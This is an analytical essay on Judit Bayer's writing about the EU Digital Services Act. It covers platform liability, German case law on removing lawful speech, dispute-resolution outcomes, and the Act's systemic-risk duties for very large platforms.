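# Judit Bayer on the EU Digital Services Act and the book Perspectives on Platform Regulation

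## The Digital Services Act and Bayer's writing on it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or display other people's content. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, the EU adopted it in October 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Judit Bayer, a Hungarian scholar of media law, has written about it since it was a draft. *Perspectives on Platform Regulation* (Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues, 2021) covers the Commission's proposal alongside laws from four other continents. Its 34 contributors do not all agree with her. *Digital Media Regulation within the European Union* (Bayer, 2024), which she wrote alone, covers the law as adopted.

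### The rule the DSA inherited

The DSA builds on the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which gave the EU its first common rule on when an internet company is liable for what its users post. Under this liability exemption, a host (a company that stores content for its users) is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, or that it removes promptly after learning of it.

If someone posts a libel on a web forum, the victim can claim damages from the author, but not from the forum's operator while it knows nothing about the post. Once she notifies the operator, it must take the post down quickly or lose its exemption from liability for that post. Losing the exemption does not in itself make the operator liable, because national defamation law decides whether it must pay. The Directive also barred member states from ordering hosts to search everything they stored for illegal material.

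American law had gone further in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects a host whether or not it knows what a user has posted. Bayer mentions one exception, copyright, in her 2021 chapter.

In the introduction to the 2021 volume, Bayer, Lorna Woods and Bernd Holznagel explain why they thought the European arrangement had become outdated. In 2000 it was easy to distinguish the firm that provided the connection, the firm that rented out server space and the person who wrote the page. Facebook arrived in 2004 and the iPhone in 2007. Within little more than a decade, people were getting much of their information from services that fitted none of those roles. These services collected and sorted posts from enormous numbers of strangers, then showed each user a selection based on data about that user.

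All four editors, the fourth being Päivi Korpisaari, return to this in the volume's conclusions. They describe a platform's contribution as ranking, recommending and moving content up or down, which is less than a newspaper editor does but more than merely disseminating information. The old exemption is poorly suited to that activity because it depends on whether a host knew about a particular illegal post. A ranking can do damage even when every post is lawful, and then there is no notice to send and nothing the host must remove.

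According to the introduction, courts also did not apply the exemption to intermediaries like eBay or a newspaper's comment section. This slightly overstates the eBay case. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice left the exemption open to a marketplace that stays neutral, but withheld it where the marketplace had helped to optimise or promote particular offers. The European Court of Human Rights decided the comment-section case, *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), and found that Estonia had not violated free expression by holding a news site liable for its readers' comments. Still, the eBay ruling supports the concern raised in the introduction, since optimising how offers appear is close to what a ranking system does.

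*Cards on the table* (2026), an explainer by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, judges the Directive less harshly. It says that the world the Directive regulated changed, not that the Directive failed.

### What the DSA kept and what it added

The DSA kept the exemption and its conditions, along with the ban on general monitoring duties. Legislators moved these provisions from the Directive into the new regulation and left most of the rest of the Directive in force.

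The Act adds many due-diligence obligations. These are duties of procedure, transparency and care that apply whether or not a service is exempt from liability for a particular item of content. A platform could remove every illegal post on time and owe no damages, yet still break the law by not giving users reasons for the removals.

The obligations grow with the type and size of the service, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers before it:

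- Every intermediary, internet access providers included, must name a contact point and set out its content rules in clear terms. All but the smaller firms must also report on their moderation every year.
- Hosts must give people a way to notify them of illegal content, and must tell a user why they have removed or demoted something of hers.
- Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' content to the public, must run a complaints system, label advertising, and disclose the main criteria behind their recommender systems (the software that selects and ranks what each user sees). Small firms escape most of this.
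- Very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess every year the systemic risks that they create, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. A systemic risk is a harm to one of several listed public interests, such as elections or public health, that arises from a service's design, operation or use.

The top tier's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, so few services reach it. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact by authors at the audit firm KPMG, counts 23 services in the 2024–25 round of audits.

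The Digital Services Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to application. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission reached a deal in the early morning of 23 April 2022, after 16 hours of talks, according to HIIG. Wikipedia's entry *Digital Services Act* says the Parliament voted on 5 July and the Council on 4 October, and the regulation, dated 19 October, entered into force on 16 November 2022. The first very large services had to comply from late August 2023, and everyone else from 17 February 2024. DSA Observatory's *The DSA and Platform Regulation Conference* (2026), held at the University of Amsterdam, marked the second anniversary of that February date to the day.

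National authorities and the Commission share supervision. Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, and a company answers to the coordinator of the country where it has its main EU establishment, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large services. Either the Commission or the coordinator can enforce their other duties, but the coordinator may act only if the Commission has not opened its own case. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The coordinators sit on the European Board for Digital Services. Watolla (2026) explains in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that the board must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks and what companies do about them.

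The 2021 texts cite the draft Act, whose article numbers differ from those in the final law. Article 35 in Bayer's chapter is the draft's provision on codes of conduct, which is now Article 45. Article 35 of the adopted Act contains the duty to reduce systemic risks. Draft Article 37, on crisis protocols, became Article 48, and the present Article 37 covers audits.

### Judit Bayer

Bayer was writing about the regulation of internet content by 2005. The publication list in Bayer (2025), *A nyilvános diskurzus jogi keretrendszerének átalakulása* ("The transformation of the legal framework of public discourse"), includes a Hungarian book from that year on internet content and freedom of opinion, and a short monograph on the liability of internet service providers for third parties' content, published in Wellington in 2007. The DSA inherited the E-Commerce Directive's exemption from this liability,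 so Bayer had been familiar with the rule for some fifteen years when she began writing about the DSA.

Bayer wrote her doctorate in constitutional law on internet regulation and her habilitation (a further qualification for university teaching, common in continental Europe) on data protection, according to the University of Münster's *Judit Bayer*. She is an associate professor of media law and international law at Budapest University of Economics and Business. The 2021 volume calls the university Budapest Business School and the 2024 book calls it Budapest Business University, both earlier English names for the same institution.

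She is also based at the Institute for Information, Telecommunication and Media Law at the University of Münster. The CV in *Digital rights of an interconnected society*, from her six-month fellowship at CAIS, a research centre in Bochum, lists her in Budapest since September 2016 and in Münster since August 2020. The Budapest post is now better documented than the Münster one. In June 2026 the Hungarian Academy of Sciences opened the procedure for her higher doctorate, a degree above the PhD, and the repository record for Bayer (2026), in *A nyilvános diskurzus jogi keretrendszerének átalakulása*, gives the Budapest university as her institution.

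Much of her writing between the early monographs and the DSA was advice to legislators. She led a study of disinformation and propaganda for the European Parliament in 2019, with an update in 2021. In 2020 she wrote a study for the Parliament with Petra Bárd on hate speech and the regulation of online content. That year she also reviewed a draft Austrian law on communication platforms for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe with Jan Kalbhenn, a Münster colleague who contributed to the 2021 volume.

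Several of Bayer's later publications are closely related to the two books. In 2022 she published an article on procedural rights as a safeguard for human rights in platform regulation, and in 2024 one on where content-ranking algorithms belong on the spectrum of risk in AI regulation. She also wrote a 2024 book chapter on how the DSA, the EU's code on disinformation and its regulation of political advertising work together. She comments on current events on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, where her posts include a January 2025 piece on Meta's change of content-moderation policy.

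### The 2021 volume

The editors of *Perspectives on Platform Regulation* recall that the book began in a Münster café. The pandemic then moved their workshops online, which allowed scholars from other continents to take part. The Münster institute hosted the series, "Hate speech and Platform Regulation", with the universities of Essex and Helsinki. Among the editors, Holznagel directs the Münster institute, Woods is professor of internet law at Essex, and Korpisaari is professor of communication law at Helsinki. The Karina and Erich Schumann Foundation paid for Bayer's stay in Münster.

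The German legal publisher Nomos released the book in 2021. It is 601 pages long and free to read online. It has an introduction, 23 chapters in five parts, and conclusions.

The first part of *Perspectives on Platform Regulation* (2021), on models of platform regulation, matters most for the DSA. In the opening chapter, "Rights and Duties of Online Platforms", Bayer examines how much freedom platforms should have over lawful content and contrasts two models of that freedom. Kalbhenn then analyses the draft DSA. His chapter headings move from ground rules for all hosts to special rules for online platforms and then to risk assessment for the very large ones, so the proposal had these tiers from the start. Woods presents the statutory duty of care, the British model in which a law obliges platforms to run their systems in a way that limits foreseeable harm. The other three chapters cover American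 reform proposals, the interoperability of messenger services, and Facebook's Oversight Board.

The second part covers places outside Europe and North America, namely Taiwan, Japan, India and Latin America. The third covers specific branches of law, such as media law and data protection, in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and Russia. The fourth has six chapters on hate speech, with topics ranging from Germany's Network Enforcement Act, an early national law on removing illegal posts, to internet shutdowns in the global south and the duties of Finnish employers. The last part has three chapters on disinformation, including one on Singapore.

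Bayer wrote only part of *Perspectives on Platform Regulation*. "Rights and Duties of Online Platforms" is Bayer's alone, and all four editors signed the conclusions. The volume credits the introduction to Bayer, Woods and Holznagel, although Bayer's own publication list adds Korpisaari as a fourth author. The other chapters present their own contributors' views, some of which run counter to Bayer's. Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou, who work on free speech at the Danish organisation Justitia, ask in their title whether such regulation is "paving a road to censorship".

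The latest dates in the conclusions' footnotes are from August 2021, about fourteen months before the EU adopted the DSA. Every judgement on the DSA in this volume therefore concerns the draft. The editors hoped their comparison would be useful while legislators were still working on the draft.

### The 2024 book

Bayer traces *Digital Media Regulation within the European Union* directly to the earlier project. In her preface she writes that the idea came in spring 2021, as the editors were finishing the manuscripts for the volume and could see a wave of digital regulation coming. (She also places the first drafts of the DSA in that spring; the Commission had in fact issued them the previous December.)

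Bayer had not expected the Commission to propose so many new laws. It kept issuing proposals on data, media freedom, and abusive lawsuits against journalists and activists, and keeping up with them added more than a year to the writing. She left out the laws on data and the directive on abusive lawsuits to keep the book manageable.

The result has three parts. The first discusses public discourse and what media freedom and pluralism mean once platforms organise most public attention. The second follows the EU's long effort to build a common media policy, up to the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. The third covers platforms, with chapters on the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (its sister law on competition), political advertising and the AI Act.

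Chapter 6, "The Digital Services Act and the Codes of Practices", is about seventy pages long. Bayer starts with the legacy of the E-Commerce Directive, then covers the adopted Act in roughly the order of its tiers: scope, liability, due diligence, the duties of online platforms, and risk management and auditing for the very large ones. A good part of the chapter concerns the codes of practice on disinformation and hate speech. These codes are examples of co-regulation, in which industry drafts rules within a legal framework and under a public authority's supervision.

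Bayer finished the manuscript in February 2024, the month the DSA began to apply in full, and in June changed only some of the article numbers. The chapter therefore interprets the adopted text, with about half a year of experience of how the DSA applied to the very large services and none of how it applied to the rest. Her later view appears in the 2025 summary of her Academy dissertation, where she calls the DSA the start of a long and complicated road.

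## Who should decide which lawful speech stays online

Legislatures define which content is illegal, and platforms only have to judge whether a post meets that definition. In *Rights and Duties of Online Platforms*, her chapter in the 2021 volume, Bayer asks how free platforms should be to remove, demote or label lawful content. She describes two extremes. At one, platforms carry all lawful content, much as telephone companies carry calls, and remove only what the law requires. At the other, a platform is private premises, and its owner decides what visitors may say.

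### The case for each pole

The argument for the strict position begins with the size of the platforms. America's largest newspaper company had a circulation of about 8.6 million in 2020, while Facebook had 190 million users in the country. When a service that big removes a post or pushes it far down the feed, the author may have no comparable way to reach the same people. Legislatures have to publicly defend the limits they set on speech, but Facebook writes its own rules and can change them when it likes.

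Some German courts accepted much of this. In August 2018 the Higher Regional Court in Munich held that Facebook could not apply a stricter standard than the state, so it had to leave lawful comments up. The court relied on contract law rather than the constitution. It found Facebook's terms incompatible with the equal standing of the two parties to a contract, because they let Facebook remove any content and made it the sole judge of whether a post broke its guidelines. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden went further in a case about a satirical post on Twitter. It struck down a clause that let Twitter revise its terms from time to time, and held that the constitutional protection of satire should keep Twitter from deleting the account.

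One argument for letting platforms decide is practical. A platform that could remove only illegal content would have to host much lawful abuse, pornography and spam, and a site for a particular community could not keep to its subject. Mchangama and Alkiviadou, the two free-speech researchers in the same volume, think platforms should be able to experiment with different rules according to their size and focus. Another argument is that giving governments a say over lawful speech is dangerous. Bayer notes that in many authoritarian states online platforms allow freedoms that people could not otherwise exercise.

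American law comes closest to leaving the decision to platforms. Section 230 protects a platform that removes material in good faith, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected", and the US Constitution binds the government but not private companies. Some German courts reached a milder version of this result, holding that a company's freedom to do business lets it set "house rules" stricter than the criminal law, as long as its terms meet the Civil Code's standards of fairness. Bayer's survey includes rulings by the Regional Court in Frankfurt on both sides. In May 2018 the court ruled against Facebook for deleting a lawful political opinion and suspending the user for 30 days, but in September it accepted the house-rules argument.

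### Two courts and a rescue ship

The case that divided the German courts most sharply began with a Facebook user's comment on a news headline, which said that the private rescue ship *Aquarius* was returning to the Mediterranean off Libya. The user wrote, "Den Schrott versenken, das ist ein illegales Schlepperschiff!" ("Sink the scrap heap, it's an illegal smugglers' ship!"). Bayer translates *Schlepperschiff* as "tugboat", but *Schlepper* is also German for a people smuggler, which is surely the meaning here. Facebook removed the comment, and the dispute went to court in Braunschweig.

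The first court decided for the user in December 2019. It held that Facebook's considerable market power gave it a heightened duty to respect fundamental rights, so judges should read its contract terms in a way that favours free opinion. Facebook also had rights to run a business and to property, and did not have to publish every lawful opinion. But the comment was not hate speech, so Facebook had no ground for removing it.

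The appeal court reversed this in February 2021, disagreeing on almost every point. It found that Facebook did not hold a dominant position in the spread of opinions and had no heightened duty, and that its guidelines did not have to be interpreted in favour of free expression. The court added that even the state does not have to give people a means of spreading their views. It classed the comment as hate speech and upheld the removal.

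Both courts accepted that Facebook may ban some lawful speech, so neither was at either of the extremes Bayer describes. They differed on what to do when a rule or a comment is ambiguous. A judge who has to favour free opinion can read "sink the scrap" as a crude view about sea rescue, while a judge without that presumption can more easily read it as a call to drown the people on board.

### Market power and human rights

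Bayer looks for a way to connect the two poles and finds two candidates, both aimed mainly at the largest companies.

One option is to regulate dominant platforms as infrastructure. The Digital Markets Act, then also a draft, would require "gatekeeper" platforms to give their business users fair terms, and American scholars were discussing whether to treat platforms as public utilities, like railroads. Such rules do not deal with speech directly. Bayer argues that a monopoly over online communication affects people as citizens as well as consumers, because it controls their access to information. German courts had held that even a monopolist need not accept everyone as a customer, although its dominance may affect how strictly a court judges its terms.

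Her other candidate is the horizontal effect of human rights, which means that they apply between private parties as well as against the state. In Germany this effect is indirect. Since the Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 1958, judges have had to interpret vague private-law concepts such as good faith in the light of constitutional rights. Bayer also cites the court's 2018 decision about a man banned from football stadiums. The court said that when exclusion seriously affects someone's part in social life, the organiser must hear that person and give reasons. She thought it was undecided whether this applied to social media.

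Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, answered much of this on 29 July 2021, in two cases about posts that Facebook had deleted as hate speech. It rejected the Munich position and held that Facebook may prohibit speech that the criminal law allows. But Facebook's terms must commit it to telling users about a removal at least afterwards, and about a planned account suspension beforehand. It must also give its reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. Facebook's 2018 terms included none of these commitments, so the court held the removal clause void and ordered the company to restore the posts. When Bayer discusses terms of service in her 2024 book, she cites only the lower courts, which makes German law look less settled than it was by then.

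In 2021, Bayer concluded that a democratic state is better placed than a company to regulate speech, because voters can hold it to account, but that the volume of content and the speed of technical change make this impractical. She found that the various approaches agree only that a platform must at least follow its own house rules. This requirement mattered when Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. The company's Oversight Board found the suspension justified but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules provided only for fixed suspensions or permanent exclusion. However, the requirement does little to protect lawful speech, because a platform can meet it by writing rules so broad that almost any removal complies, which is what the Munich court had objected to.

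Two years earlier, Bayer (2019) had made bolder proposals in *Between Anarchy and Censorship*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS. She recommended that EU law forbid platforms to discriminate between viewpoints when they organise content. She also wanted platforms to favour trustworthy sources, which is hard to combine with neutrality when people disagree about whom to trust. She argued that platforms should not be liable for users' posts, because companies cannot offer the safeguards of a court and will delete lawful posts to avoid fines.

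Her example was Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Soon after it took effect, Twitter and Facebook were policing a far-right party's posts about migrants, and the satirical magazine *Titanic* temporarily lost access to its account after parodying one of those posts. For less obvious cases, Bayer preferred "notice-and-notice", in which the platform forwards a complaint to the author and leaves the author and complainant to settle it. The EU adopted neither this system nor a neutrality rule.

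### What the adopted Act requires

Article 14 of the DSA requires intermediaries to set out their content rules and to apply them with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism. Bayer sees several of the German courts' principles in this provision. The article *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* similarly concludes that Article 14 can, in principle, give fundamental rights indirect horizontal effect between platforms and users, if it is applied in line with European and international human rights standards. However, the duty to consider these rights when applying restrictions does not specify which lawful speech a platform may restrict.

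Bayer thinks the Act left users worse off in one respect. She reads Article 14 as allowing platforms to change their terms unilaterally if they inform users, and argues that it overrides the German rule behind the Dresden judgment against Twitter. Her reading is open to doubt, because a duty to announce changes does not obviously give platforms permission to make them, and the Act leaves EU consumer law, including the law on unfair contract terms, in force.

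The Act is much more specific about procedure. The statement of reasons that hosts must give users under Article 17 also covers suspended accounts and posts that lose their advertising income. In it, the host must give the legal or contractual ground, say whether software made the decision, state how long the restriction lasts and explain how to challenge it. Article 20 gives users at least six months to use a platform's free complaints system, and software alone may not decide the complaint. People can also complain if a platform leaves up a post they reported.

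Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a Digital Services Coordinator. They pay little or nothing, but the body's decision does not bind the platform, and both sides can still go to court.

Bayer (2022), in *Procedural rights as safeguard for human rights in platform regulation*, argues that platforms owe their users something like due process because they act as proxies for state authority when they govern content. In 2024 Bayer calls them "the lengthened hand of the state administration" and concludes that users should have the safeguards they would have against an authority. This argument works well for illegal content, which the law requires platforms to remove, but less well when a platform enforces its own rules. For those cases she has a better argument, by analogy with labour and consumer law, where legislators protect the weaker party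 to a contract. She still thinks legal theory has not settled how far platforms may go in writing their terms, or whether users have a right to publish lawful content on them.

### How users have fared

Bayer welcomed the complaint procedures but wondered why anyone would use a dispute body whose decisions are not binding. Many people have used one. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible.

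Getting platforms to cooperate has been harder. In the first period, the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, but this includes cases that users won by default. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent no content, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it. Meta carried out about half of the decisions it responded to, RTÉ reported.

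Defaults were even more common in the following year. Of roughly 10,300 decisions, 72% went to the user only because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The results varied by type of dispute:

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
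|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's own content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

People dispute the decisions they think are wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They do show that the procedure mostly benefits people who want content removed. Roughly four in five of the reviewed cases that platforms lost were about content they had left up, so the centre told platforms to take posts down far more often than to restore them. People with suspended accounts, who perhaps have the most to lose, hardly ever got a review of the content.

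The centre's test is also close to the minimum Bayer proposed in 2021. The centre checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any human rights standards the platform applies to them, and does not take disputes about illegal content.

Internal complaints are far more numerous. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This is a strong argument for the procedural approach, even if many of the reversals concerned trivial posts.

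### Over-removal, cost and the charge of censorship

Mchangama and Alkiviadou doubt that governments can press platforms to remove illegal speech without also causing them to remove lawful speech. Courts in Council of Europe states took more than 775 days on average to reach a first-instance verdict in a hate-speech case, while the German law expected companies to decide the clearest cases within 24 hours. Facebook removed 2.5 million items as hate speech in the first quarter of 2018 and 25.2 million in the first quarter of 2021. Mchangama and Alkiviadou say only that such laws "arguably" contributed to the increase. The figures cover removals under Facebook's own standards, and its automated detection improved greatly over the same period, so they cannot show how much the German law contributed.

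Bayer had made the same criticism of the German law in 2019. The DSA addresses part of it, because it sets no 24-hour deadline and gives authors a way to appeal. It does not remove the incentive altogether, since a host that ignores a valid notice can still lose its liability exemption.

The deeper disagreement is over which human rights standard platforms should follow. Mchangama and Alkiviadou want them to start from the UN's civil and political rights covenant, which they read as protecting even deeply offensive speech short of incitement. They consider the European Court of Human Rights a poor guide. In *Vejdeland v Sweden* (2012), for example, the court accepted the conviction of people who had left homophobic leaflets in school lockers, although the leaflets did not call for hateful acts. Bayer's second bridge, horizontal effect, protects speech only as well as the rights that judges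 apply. Article 14 refers to the EU Charter, which gives free expression the same meaning as the European Convention does. A platform could therefore respect fundamental rights in the European sense and still remove much that Mchangama and Alkiviadou would keep.

Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, generally supported the draft law, which legislators were still negotiating, but objected to the cost of its procedures. She pointed out that every removal would set off notices, appeals and reports, and YouTube alone removes some four billion comments a year. A platform can save money by moderating less, but its users and advertisers may then leave, so smaller companies would struggle while Facebook and YouTube could afford to comply. She also doubted that appeals are the best way to find mistakes, because spammers file them in bulk and men appeal more than women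 do. Reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer results for the same money.

Legislators met some of these concerns. The adopted Act spares small firms the complaint and dispute duties, and no host has to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content. But a firm with 60 employees still has to run the whole system. The 50 million reversals show that appeals correct many mistakes, but not whether random checks would have corrected more mistakes, or more serious ones. Bayer prefers appeals for a different reason. Moderation decisions have to balance conflicting rights case by case, and the courts could never handle so many. Random checks would improve the system but would not give any particular user a remedy.

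Since 2025, American politicians have made a broader accusation. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that the DSA makes platforms censor lawful political speech, and that this affects Americans because companies tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. The accusation reflects an older difference. *Platform regulation of hate speech* describes Europeans as worried about what stays online, and Americans as worried about who takes it down, especially if it is the government. The concern also extends beyond the United States and party politics. In *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) write that the Act could improve respect for rights but is prone to misuse as a censorship tool in its present form.

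The European Commission has a good answer to the claim that European officials order most removals. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal under EU or national law. The DSA also makes no kind of speech illegal by itself. But platforms may write stricter terms because they expect trouble from regulators, and the 99% would include removals under those terms. The American charge is therefore strongest against the duty of very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, because lawful speech can contribute to those risks too.

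## The case for regulating platforms as systems that carry risk

The duty to reduce systemic risks comes from an argument the four editors made in the conclusions of the 2021 volume, while the DSA was still a draft. They argued that the way platforms spread posts causes much of the damage, and that a law applied to posts one by one will miss it.

### Five changes in public communication

The editors name five features that distinguish platforms from twentieth-century newspapers and broadcasters: open access to publishing, personal data, advertising that depends on attention, algorithms, and concentration.

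Owners, editors and journalists used to filter what reached the public, and most people could not afford to publish. Now anyone can publish to the world, even people who cannot write, because they can post pictures or videos. Platforms collect data about these people and use it to choose the posts and advertisements each of them sees.

Commercial television also sold its viewers' attention, and the editors repeat the familiar complaint that this made programmes simpler. But a broadcaster needed programmes that many people would watch, while a platform can pick out the people most likely to respond to a divisive subject and show it to them. Broadcasters also had separate staff to sell advertisements and choose programmes. On a platform, algorithms do both jobs and are designed to hold attention in both.

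The editors draw on a July 2021 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, which warned that this business model makes it harder to tell fact from opinion and content from advertising. The court was explaining why public broadcasters still mattered, in a case about their funding, and did not rule on any platform's conduct.

Finally, a few companies dominate. Facebook had 2.85 billion users in March 2021 and a profit margin of about 36%. The editors concede that no single post reaches all those users, but the company can influence how many people each post reaches. They think this power justifies the draft's heavier duties for the largest platforms.

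How much of the harm comes from ranking is less clear. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, whom the editors cite, found in 2018 that false news spread further and faster than true news on Twitter. But their data began in 2006, and Twitter showed posts mostly in chronological order until 2016. They also concluded that people, more than automated accounts, caused the difference. Better ranking would therefore leave part of the problem in place, although the retweet button people used to spread posts was also a design choice.

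### Railways, power plants and platforms

Someone who denied in a bar that Covid-19 exists could mislead a few listeners, but the same claim on a platform could reach a huge audience, and the platform's software might promote it. The editors infer that the harm comes from the combination of content and distribution. They note that the European Court of Human Rights protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs, so a state cannot ban every false or unpleasant claim. They therefore want the law to act on what they call the "distribution logic" of platforms.

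They compare platforms to railways, cars and power plants, whose operators should know the dangers and do what they can to reduce them. The comparison is a good argument for regulating before harm occurs, since rail regulators check signals without waiting for a crash.

The comparison is weaker in two respects, both of which the editors concede. A railway usually has to compensate passengers it injures, which gives it a financial reason to look for hazards, but a platform is generally exempt from liability for the damage its users' posts do. A regulator can also count crashes to see whether new signals have helped, whereas the editors say the indirect harms of platforms "are not measurable". They ask how anyone could then ensure that the protective measures succeed, and leave the question largely open.

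"Not measurable" is too strong. A platform can change the ranking for a random group of users and compare what they see, share and believe with everyone else. Linking those differences to an election result or to people's trust in one another is difficult. Also, everyone agrees that a derailment is bad, but people disagree about what a healthy public debate looks like, a difference the editors do not discuss.

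### Is reducing reach neutral?

The editors want to reduce the spread of false beliefs and conspiracy theories to a level "which is tolerable in a constitutional democracy", without banning such beliefs or stigmatising the people who hold them. They present this as an alternative to fighting particular content, but reducing the reach of false beliefs requires first deciding which beliefs are false. The editors ask how to verify information at the speed of online communication but do not offer a method.

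Some measures avoid the problem because they affect true and false posts alike, such as limiting forwarding, removing fake accounts or showing posts in chronological order. Other measures depend on content, including some that are milder than removal. For example, in its second annual report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) mentions cutting off advertising income for content that fact-checkers have found false.

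The idea of a tolerable level is also awkward, because someone would have to decide which minorities may not grow. The editors think a democracy can tolerate a small minority of extremists but not a large one, yet minorities use elections to try to become majorities. The Board is more careful, writing that risk to civic discourse is not a "catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant, and that people have to tolerate lawful statements that some consider controversial. It also reports civil society groups' complaint that limiting the visibility of political content can itself damage civic discourse.

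### The British duty of care and the European version

Woods's chapter in the 2021 volume presents the statutory duty of care, an idea she developed earlier with William Perrin for the Carnegie UK Trust. They borrowed from health and safety law, which requires employers to take reasonable care to protect people without Parliament having to list every dangerous machine. Platforms would likewise have to take reasonable care to protect people, without Parliament having to list every hazard.

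The British government's draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 proposed that Ofcom, the media and telecoms regulator, supervise online platforms. Platforms would need systems to remove illegal content quickly once someone reported it and to protect children from specified kinds of harmful content.

The British bill is based on a duty to assess risk, which also applies to many smaller services. In the draft DSA that Kalbhenn analyses, this was an extra duty for the largest platforms, on top of detailed procedural rules for the others. The editors nevertheless treated the two as versions of the same approach.

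The two laws then diverged on lawful speech. British legislators dropped the proposed duties on lawful content that may harm adults before passing the Online Safety Act in 2023, while the EU widened its rules. In the draft DSA, a threat to elections or public health counted as a systemic risk only if it came from intentional manipulation of the service, for example by networks of fake accounts. The adopted DSA has no such condition, so platforms must also assess harm from their ordinary operation. This makes it closer to the editors' argument than the draft they were discussing.

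### From assessment to mitigation

Under Article 34, very large services must assess their systemic risks, and under Article 35 they must reduce those risks. Suppose that shortly before an election in Slovakia, a false claim that voting day has changed spreads on a large video platform.

The platform should have considered this kind of event in advance. Article 34 names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
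- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections or public security
- negative effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence, or people's physical and mental well-being

A post that gives a false election date belongs in the third group, even where no law forbids it. The word "disinformation" appears in neither article, only in the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act.

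The platform must then look for causes in its own service. Its recommender system may favour the video because people react to it, its payment scheme may reward the person who made it, and fake accounts may be promoting it. The platform must also consider regional and linguistic differences. Bayer cites a study from the pandemic in which platforms responded better to false claims in countries such as Germany and Spain than in Slovakia, Slovenia or Bulgaria. If a platform has few Slovak-speaking moderators, the resulting risk in Slovakia may not be visible in its European averages.

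Platforms then estimate the severity and probability of each risk, for which the Act gives no formula. Watolla compared the methods in the platforms' published reports. X judges severity by how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether it can be repaired, while TikTok also considers who suffers it. Snapchat has three levels of severity, Pinterest four and Meta five, and Google gives no scale. Most platforms estimate the risk before and after their countermeasures. Facebook, for instance, rated hate speech tier 4 before and tier 2 after, but readers cannot compare that with Pinterest's drop from "medium" to "low" for illegal content.

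Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, with particular regard to fundamental rights. It lists types of measure the platform may choose from. In the Slovak case, the platform could hire moderators who know the language, change how its software ranks election videos, label deepfakes, stop paying for misleading videos, or direct users to the electoral authority. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) give more specific advice for elections.

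The platform sends its report to the Commission and its national coordinator, and later publishes a version without confidential details. It must assess the risks every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

### Bayer on responsibility without liability

In her 2024 book, Bayer explains the adopted Act by separating content moderation from content governance. She uses "content moderation" narrowly, to mean removing illegal posts, which the old liability rules cover. Content governance means ranking and recommending everything else, and belongs under due diligence. She admits that the two overlap. Illegal content is itself one of the systemic risks, and the Act's own definition of moderation includes moving a post down the feed.

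Bayer thinks the Act's definition of an online platform leaves out what platforms mainly do, which is rank posts, even though ranking gave rise to most of the policy concerns. The definition describes a service that stores and disseminates information "at the request of" its users, but users don't ask a platform to rank posts in the way that earns it the most money. Bayer concludes that ranking serves the platform, though users also benefit, since few could read everything their contacts post.

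Bayer gives three reasons why legislators did not write hard rules for ranking. The systems were opaque and changed constantly, so even company representatives often did not know exactly what their algorithms were doing. Users contributed to the algorithms' effects by liking and sharing. Finally, strict rules on lawful content would restrict free expression.

She also explains why the Act does not punish careless platforms by making them liable for their users' posts. Liability would put platforms in the position of speakers, who have rights as well as duties. A platform could then claim a newspaper's freedom to promote its own agenda and discriminate between opinions. In Bayer's view, that would make the largest platforms the most powerful publishers ever, at the expense of the people who write the posts. This answers the liability half of the railway problem well, but it leaves the regulator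 to supply the pressure that lawsuits put on a railway.

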